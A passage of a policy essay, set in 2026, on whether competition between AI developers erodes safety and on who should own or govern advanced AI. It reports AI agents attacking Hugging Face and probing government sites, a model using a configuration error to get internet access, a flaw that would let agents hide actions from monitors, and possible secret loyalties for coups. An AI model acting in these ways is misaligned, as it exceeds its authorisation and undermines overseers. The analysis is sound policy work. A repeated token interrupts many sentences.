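*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the model a disaster is equally bad for every team. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls on whoever ignores safety. Safe developers pay more and progress more slowly, but unsafe ones may suffer from their own recklessness, and the outcome depends on how many rounds of development remain before somebody wins. This second assumption is closer to how ordinary commercial harm works, since a developer whose product leaks its customers' data can lose those customers. A loss of human control, however, would extend beyond the company responsible.

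*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gains a big advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe, competitors will race however bad the catastrophe would be. In standard investment theory, by contrast, firms should delay an irreversible decision when a mistake would be very costly. A company that expects its rival to take the same gamble next month faces the same danger whether or not it waits, so only the advantage of winning affects its decision. This reasoning does not hold if waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, or would give somebody time to make the technology safer.

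Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with a single winner. Real developers release AI models every few months and often catch up after falling behind, so coming second does them less harm. In the modelled race, no customer, regulator or employee can intervene either.

In the model, two government laboratories that feared each other would cut safety just as companies would, so the model is better evidence about rivalry than about profit. Profit would make the race more dangerous if it increased enmity, as it might when a rival's success would take most of a company's revenue, or if it drew in more teams.

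### A weaker promise and bigger bills

Anthropic gave the clearest example of rivalry changing a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will add as its models become more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that a new version had dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

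This closely resembles the leader in the model, whose safety measures are limited by the size of its lead. Anthropic can argue that if it stopped alone, somebody less careful would take the lead, and it may be right. But that is a defence of letting rivalry affect the decision, so it supports the causal claim.

Anthropic also has large bills to pay. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate even $417 billion is more than six years of revenue. The company therefore has to keep growing quickly, and its customers can leave for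 a better model.

Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He frequently criticizes the AI companies, and a prospectus has to list whatever might go wrong. Still, there are few more direct statements that competition gives a developer a reason to delegate its research to AI.

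Anthropic could survive a delay of several months, however. According to Mowshowitz, it has $131 billion in hand and had a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. A delay would mainly risk its position in the market.

### How much research Anthropic has handed to Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude directs the work under human supervision, so people can still overrule it.

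Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the figure hard for an outsider to check. The figure also measures work rather than influence. One person who decides what the next model should be trained to do may matter more than thousands of experiments that Claude runs by itself. Supervision also varies a lot in quality. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests, and a busy researcher might do the same.

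The 26% figure doesn't measure speed either. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. To double the overall speed, people would have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast, presumably because Claude helps with that too. So 26% probably understates how much Anthropic depends on its own model.

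None of this proves that rivalry caused the delegation. A charity with the same model would probably also use it for research, but it might be more willing to stop if it didn't expect a competitor to carry on.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition decided everything, developers would never stop. In 2026 two of the leading ones stopped or held something back several times.

| When in 2026 | What the company did | Why |
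|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | By choice, on its chief executive's account |
| July and August | OpenAI restricted internal use of its models, paused some training and held back its largest run | After an incident, and after a warning about a new model |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused some training | After incidents |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | After incidents and under outside pressure |
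| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | By choice after failed tests, but amid incidents and pressure |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | By choice, on its chief executive's account, amid calls to slow down |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the measures OpenAI took over the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped its models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI also paused because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

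OpenAI admits that these measures brought significant costs and delays. It estimates that the new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Staff are expected to pause that activity if they receive a serious alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A company that cared only about winning would not have accepted these costs and delays. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company moved resources towards safety.

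But OpenAI did so after its agents had attacked another company, and it plans to delegate more to AI. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If they do, the people who decide whether to pause will depend on AI to alert them to problems.

OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers and technology experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

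The Indian Express's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* gives a different reason for the pause: a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Either way, OpenAI paused in response to something its models had already done. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

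Six days is very little time to look for unknown gaps, though it may be enough to close known ones. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a free choice. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A safety policy is supposed to make a company hold back a product over such a result. But OpenAI did so within days of its second pause, when releasing a model that ignored its limits would have been especially embarrassing.

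Withholding a model from the public protects customers, but its developer can still use it internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased model carried out most of it.

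Anthropic's August pause was also a reaction, coming a month after the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos may be the strongest evidence of voluntary restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is hostile to the company, cites a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it held the model back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot easily confirm that loss. If he is right, Anthropic accepted a commercial loss in the same months that it abandoned its promise to pause.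 A company can evidently be more careful than its policy requires, but the public then has to rely on the company's judgement each time.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei (2026), who heads one of the leading AI developers, accepts much of the claim about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks of AI worse. His two reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

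Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
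3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Some kinds of coordination between developers are "legally challenging", as Amodei puts it, and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel.

The essay also links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees. They signed voluntarily, but the letter put internal pressure on their employers. Signing a letter can't halt a training run, though a developer that lost many of its employees would find it hard to continue. The letter's effect is hard to judge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at the company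 for weeks. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too.

Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. He also notes a more cynical reading of the essay as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the same practice. He calls this a race to the top. It works best if Anthropic leads the field, but he concedes that being ahead also makes the field move faster.

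Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into both races at once, which is a bad bargain if the safety standard at the "top" is still too low. The objection seems fair, because a good practice can spread to every developer while they all get closer to models that nobody can control. The recruits' stories do show, however, that rivalry can also push companies toward safer practices.

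Amodei also announced two delays. Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable. He said that no safety incident had caused the six-week delay. The delay was therefore voluntary, but another company's accident had some influence, since the September essay says that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

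The 14-day wait is very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Amodei would like the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. In both cases the real delay would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Tech Trenches adds that safety and security research are exempt, and that Anthropic decides what counts as such research.

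Anthropic asks for a 60-day wait when everyone must accept it, but adopts a 14-day wait when it acts alone. This difference fits the claim that competition limits restraint. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says the company may extend it.

Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and so can't confirm the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October filing. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But Anthropic kept releasing commercial products, including two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

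Anthropic let in evaluators from METR in October, and they could eventually make such delays easier to check. Mowshowitz says that they and their counterparts at OpenAI lack an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Competition between the companies therefore limits a measure that was meant to make their restraint believable.

### Can OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules bind them?

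Both companies have unusual legal structures meant to keep them from making decisions based on profit alone. Each runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a Delaware corporate form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose. Anthropic's public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The form allows restraint but does little to require it. Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a choice a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who thinks a company is racing recklessly cannot. But directors who delay a profitable model also have a good defense against angry investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic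 has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

OpenAI's structure has had the most serious test. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, and the dismissal was soon reversed. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out when nearly all the employees wanted him back, which shows that an employees' letter can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it.

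Investors then pushed to change the structure. *Obsolete* describes reports that OpenAI had to restructure to keep $6.6 billion it had raised in 2024. *AI Roundup 135* reports that by September 2025, $19 billion of OpenAI's funding depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware threatened to block the restructuring.

They let it go ahead that October, subject to conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. On paper this is stricter than ordinary balancing. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at first, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also received shares worth more than $100 billion and will have more to spend on good causes if OpenAI grows, so it has a reason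 to dislike delay even though it is a charity.

Anthropic has tried to avoid such a conflict. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that pays nothing and the trustees can't sell. The share lets the five trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust can't itself dismiss the chief executive, but a board it controlled could.

It is less clear that the trust controls the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Without that committee's consent, the trust can choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

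Anthropic's seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have gone and their special votes have lapsed, the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then, but he considers it a good general governance body without a particular focus on AI safety.

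This arrangement protects Anthropic from its shareholders quite well. Even an investor who bought every ordinary share on offer could not force the company to train its next model sooner. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public purpose, which suggests that they took that purpose seriously. But the structure does little to stop the founders from racing if they decide to. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

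Removing the profit motive also would not remove enmity, which drives the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A trustee with no money at stake could agree with him and elect directors who would keep building for the same reason.

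## Would governments or other owners keep better control of AI?

Some owners might keep better control of AI than competing companies do, so whether corporate control speeds up the loss of human control depends on what would replace it. The claim is probably true if the alternative is a single international project with no rivals, which is the arrangement most likely to work but also the hardest to set up. It is doubtful if the alternative is a national project racing against another country's, and probably false if the alternative is publishing the most capable models for anybody to use.

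Each of these arrangements would change how fast the race goes, the chance of stopping it, how much say the public has and how much power a few people gain. They also differ in whether anyone could set them up now.

### Competing companies under regulation

The strongest argument for leaving AI to several companies is that each limits what the others can do. A developer that mistreats its customers or staff can lose them to a rival, and a government can regulate all the developers without owning any. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that the American government already controls private arms manufacturers more closely than most businesses. It is their main buyer, it places its own staff in their factories, and it can order them to put its contracts first.

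The government has asked much less of AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team would check the monitoring and an outside auditor would assess it. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

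The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Its signatories accept only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

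An outside auditor is an improvement if it finds problems the company missed. But the auditor reports to the board of the company it is auditing, and a company that ignored the findings would risk embarrassment, not a fine. None of the promises limits how quickly a company may build its next model.

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, which is around the start of February. As of December 2026, American policy on frontier developers still rests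 largely on the developers' own promises.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the authors of the race model, makes the main case for keeping the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in companies. He calls his proposal Open Global Investment (OGI). In one version, a listed American company, which he calls AGI Corp, would work like this:

1. People anywhere in the world can buy its shares. Some classes of share carry one vote each and others carry ten or 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accept a set of rules for responsible AI might be able to buy the stronger ones.
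2. Foreign governments can invest too, including America's rivals, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
3. The American government sets safety standards. It can block a product, or halt development until the company meets them.
4. The same government promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.
5. The company puts some of its data centres abroad, so that no government could easily seize everything.

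Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to the data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries sent regular signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could halt them by staying silent. He intends this to protect against an American seizure of the company. It would also give people outside the United States a way to stop the AI, which few other proposals do.

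Bostrom's main argument is that property rights are old and well tested, while a new institution designed for AGI would have no track record. Wide ownership of an AI company would give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend its independence. It might also make a rival government less desperate to win the race to AGI, since it would share in the profits even if it lost. Bostrom grants that the shares foreigners can buy today are certainly not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

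Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everybody has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

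This comparison works better for money than for control. If 1% of AGI Corp's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely as well. But a company's founders might keep control for themselves, as Anthropic's founders did when it sold shares to the public.

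Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts the published criticism into three kinds. Some critics think the model won't work, because China limits foreign investment and even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to seize such a company. Bostrom answers that this affects how likely the model is, not how desirable, and that investors in American bonds evidently still trust the government to keep its financial promises. But repaying bondholders is easier than leaving a company alone once it has become essential to national security.

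Other critics object that the model doesn't address misuse or AI that escapes control, and doesn't build towards a pause. Bostrom replies that governments could add rules on most of these, but that anyone who wants a pause needs a different proposal. Wei Dai argues that the model rewards the founders and early investors who increased the danger. Bostrom thinks it might be unfair to punish people financially for following the incentives of the time, and that praise and blame are better tools. He would accept higher taxes on very large gains.

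Bostrom wants influential investors to resist a government that tries to take their property. But the same investors would also have reason to resist a government that halted development for a year, because they would lose money. Stronger protection from seizure may therefore make it harder for the government to use the powers that Bostrom's model leaves it.

OGI also doesn't settle how fast the race would be, because Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. A single company with a long lead would have time to pause for safety tests. Several companies would compete much as they do now, but with more shareholders. To leave only one, the government might have to restrict rivals' access to chips and let AGI Corp buy those rivals, which would make it extraordinarily powerful.

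### A national project

A government could instead take over the leading developers and run one project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* for this idea. The main appeal of such a project is that one order could stop the work. It would also have no domestic competitor and no investors expecting a return. It could guard its models as military secrets, and its head would ultimately answer to an elected president.

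Secrecy would weaken that last advantage, because voters can't judge a project they have never heard of. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died and he became president. Companies keep secrets too, but their employees can resign and publish open letters without facing the penalties for revealing state secrets.

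The power to stop also helps only if whoever holds it wants to use it. Trump has rejected a slowdown, so a national project under the present administration might move faster than the companies, two of which paused several times in 2026. Such a project seems unlikely anyway, because the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

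### AI-enabled coups

Putting AI under one authority also makes it easier for somebody to take power with it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could do this using AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and hacking. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that inspectors would struggle to find. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to seize the state.

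*AI-enabled coups* points out that such AI could replace the soldiers and officials whom even dictators now need, and who might refuse an order. No AI-enabled coup has happened. AI systems might be trained to reject illegal orders, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely refused to take part.

Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, so the danger exists under both corporate and government ownership. A national project would put all of them in one chain of command. With private companies, a president who wanted a loyal AI army would need a developer's cooperation, and a chief executive who wanted one would have to hide it from the government. Bostrom similarly says his model gives both the company and the government something like a veto. This protection disappears if the company and the government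 plot together.

Some of the remedies would work under any owner. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the best systems, and having governments buy critical AI from independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty. A government that relies on one supplier has a 5% chance that its whole system is compromised. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all are compromised falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. The government would still need to stop one compromised model from disabling the others.

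Using AI to install a human dictator could lead to AI that nobody controls, which some might consider worse. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI with the seizure of power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself.

### Rivalry between states

Merging every American developer into one project would end the race among them but not the race with China. Governments might have a stronger reason than companies to cut safety measures, because a government that falls behind may fear for its country's survival, which is a greater loss than bankruptcy. Bostrom expects that other countries would have more reason to build their own AI in response to a national project than in response to a company whose shares they could buy.

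The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American limits on chip exports were not part of the discussion. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

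Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Afterwards, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, however, reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

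Meanwhile, the United States and China kept competing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the summit the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* repeats a report that he said both leaders want regulations, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

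By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other about accidents and had an unwritten understanding about weapons. These arrangements are worth having, but they would not delay the training of a more capable model. A warning, for example, could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

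### An international project

A joint project by the leading countries could end both races. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. With no competitors, the project could stop to fix a problem without falling behind a less careful developer.

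Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives another reason to prefer such a project. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anybody planning it. The note therefore tentatively concludes that a coalition of democracies should run the project. But such a coalition would leave out China, so it would not end the most important rivalry.

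Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to build a worldwide satellite network. Members provided money and received votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, but one of its governing bodies gave each country a single vote. Bostrom points out that Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a rival, Intersputnik. An AGI project would need a binding ban on all other projects to have a monopoly. Employing staff from many countries would also make it hard to protect the AI models from spies, a problem that CERN, the European physics laboratory often proposed as a template, does not have.

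Bostrom concedes that countries might accept a joint project more readily than an American company with foreign shareholders. But two governments that have not put their understanding about military AI in writing are far from closing their own AI programmes. A monopoly would also be tempting to capture. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if powerful people or AI systems captured a central body that enforced safety rules, they could disable the rules or use them as a weapon.

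### Open models

Developers could spread control much further by publishing their models so that anybody can download, study and change them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the abandonment of open research at the time of GPT-3 "the most consequential pathway not taken". It argues that capability and accountability might have developed together under open research, whereas companies now add accountability afterwards. Outsiders could test a developer's claims themselves, and no small group would have exclusive access to the best systems.

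Openness has a serious drawback, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. If researchers found a dangerous flaw a month after release, the developer could publish a warning and a corrected version, but users could keep the old one. Publishing a model also lets slower developers catch up without doing the same work, which shrinks the leader's advantage and makes it harder for the leader to pause. One compromise would be to give auditors, universities and several governments full access without letting the public download the model. This would make secret loyalties easier to find and still leave somebody able to switch the model off.

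### How the arrangements compare

The table gives a rough judgement of each arrangement. It lists wide shareholding and open models separately because wide shareholding spreads ownership of a company, while open models spread the technology.

| Arrangement | Speed of the race | Ability to stop | Accountability to the public | Concentration of power | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies under regulation | Fast | Weak unless a law binds them all | Through regulators and courts | Medium | Exists, with weak rules |
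| National project | Fast if other countries compete | One order, in one country | Elections, but much secrecy | Very high | Unlikely |
| International project with a monopoly | Slow | Strong if members agree | Indirect, through governments | High, but shared | Very unlikely |
| Companies with wide shareholding | Depends on how many there are | Company or host government | Regulation and unequal share votes | Low to high, depending on votes | Partly exists |
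| Open models | Fast | Almost none after release | Anyone can inspect, nobody is in charge | Low | Yes |

Algon also finds a trade-off, in a comparison that uses Algon's judgement to fill gaps in Bostrom's opinions. Algon rates national and international projects as somewhat better able to enforce safety standards than OGI, but expects them to take years to set up instead of months. If capable AI arrives within a few years, an arrangement that takes ten years to negotiate would be too late to control its development.

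Most of the benefit of government ownership comes from the power to stop training, which a government can have without owning the developers. A law could let a regulator halt training at every developer in the country at once. The companies would keep their separate owners, which makes a coup harder, and courts could review the regulator's decisions. Foreign developers could continue, so the United States and China would each be more willing to use such a law if the other could show that it was obeying a similar one.

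## Should companies run by AI be banned, allowed or registered?

Registering AI-run companies looks the most useful option, provided the register names a person who has to answer for what the company does. The American bans on AI managers are mostly about job titles, and a company can easily get around them. Argentina's plan to allow AI-run companies would do little to help an injured person find out whose AI did the damage. But any of these rules can fail if companies are free to register elsewhere.

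### Keeping AI out of management

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have denied AI legal personhood. That doesn't stop software from running a company, because the company is already a legal person.

Two state bills go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would bar AI from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. The Missouri Senate's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, as introduced, has almost the same wording. Under either bill, a company couldn't name a program chief executive of a subsidiary, as NetDragon did in 2022.

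But a company could keep the program and give somebody else the title. Suppose the vending machine company hires a retired accountant as manager, under a contract that requires her to do whatever the software recommends. No AI holds a post, and the software still sets the price of water. LoPucki's nominee directors show that such people are not hard to find.

It is less clear how the bills would treat Bayern's LLC, whose operating agreement commits it to follow a program's output. Nobody appoints the program to a position, but a judge might decide that it has a "similar role" to a manager. Neither bill defines that phrase, and both define AI broadly enough to include software that follows fixed rules. The bills would not apply to the LLC if a judge read the phrase narrowly, but a broad reading could cover even the pricing software that many ordinary shops use.

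A ban on giving AIs management titles could also encourage companies to hide that an AI manages them, because a company could comply by giving the title to an accountant who follows the AI's instructions.

The bills' less conspicuous rules on oversight might do more good. Anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety would have to maintain proper oversight of it. Failure to do so could count as negligence, and calling the system "aligned" would be no excuse. The food distributor that owns the vending subsidiary would probably have this duty no matter who was named as manager. A court would still have to decide whether approving 4,000 decisions a week in batches was proper oversight.

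Both bills also address subsidiaries with too little money to pay their victims. In Ohio, a victim could reach the parent company's assets only by proving one of three things:

- somebody deliberately left the subsidiary short of capital to avoid paying damages;
- somebody used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability;
- the parent directly controlled the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

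Missouri's grounds are nearly identical. If the vending subsidiary held $1 million and its sandwiches caused $50 million of harm, the patients could struggle to prove that the distributor had set the amount at $1 million for that purpose.

It is still reasonable to require human managers, because they can refuse an order or go to prison. The requirement adds little burden while AI managers need human help. A better law might require a person to make particular decisions, such as signing a ten-year lease or changing the software's goal. Inspectors would then have to establish whether that person had made the decision or only signed the paperwork.

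### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to attract the companies that Ohio's bill would forbid. It announced a bill for a new companies law on 29 May 2026 and formally sent it to the Senate the following Monday, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*.

Article 14 of the executive's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its AI does to others.

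The draft's general articles require at least one shareholder, but the shareholder need not be human. A company can own an automated company and itself be owned by another company. Shareholders normally have limited liability, but anyone who lends their name to a hidden owner has unlimited liability.

A court could also disregard the company's separate personality if somebody used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. The victims would not have to prove that anyone intended fraud or harm. Courts would have to use this power sparingly, but on this point Argentina's permissive bill might help a poisoned patient more than Ohio's ban would.

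Reports differ on whether the company could do without human managers as well as employees. According to elDiarioAR, it could. In July, CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported that corporate lawyers believed it would need a human administrator, who would have to supervise the AI's decisions. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told senators that an automated company is a kind of ordinary share company and keeps all the same duties, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). But Article 14 applies to every type of company in the bill and doesn't mention administrators. It would be safer for that article to require a human administrator explicitly.

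### Milei and Harari

President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times* in June. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* quotes him comparing it to the Dutch East India Company, whose founding in 1602 he says gave the world limited liability and unleashed capitalism. An official described a more practical aim to elDiarioAR, getting the makers of new AI to form their companies in Argentina. In the official's example, a newspaper hires a company consisting of an algorithm that writes articles, and the company pays for any harm out of its own funds.

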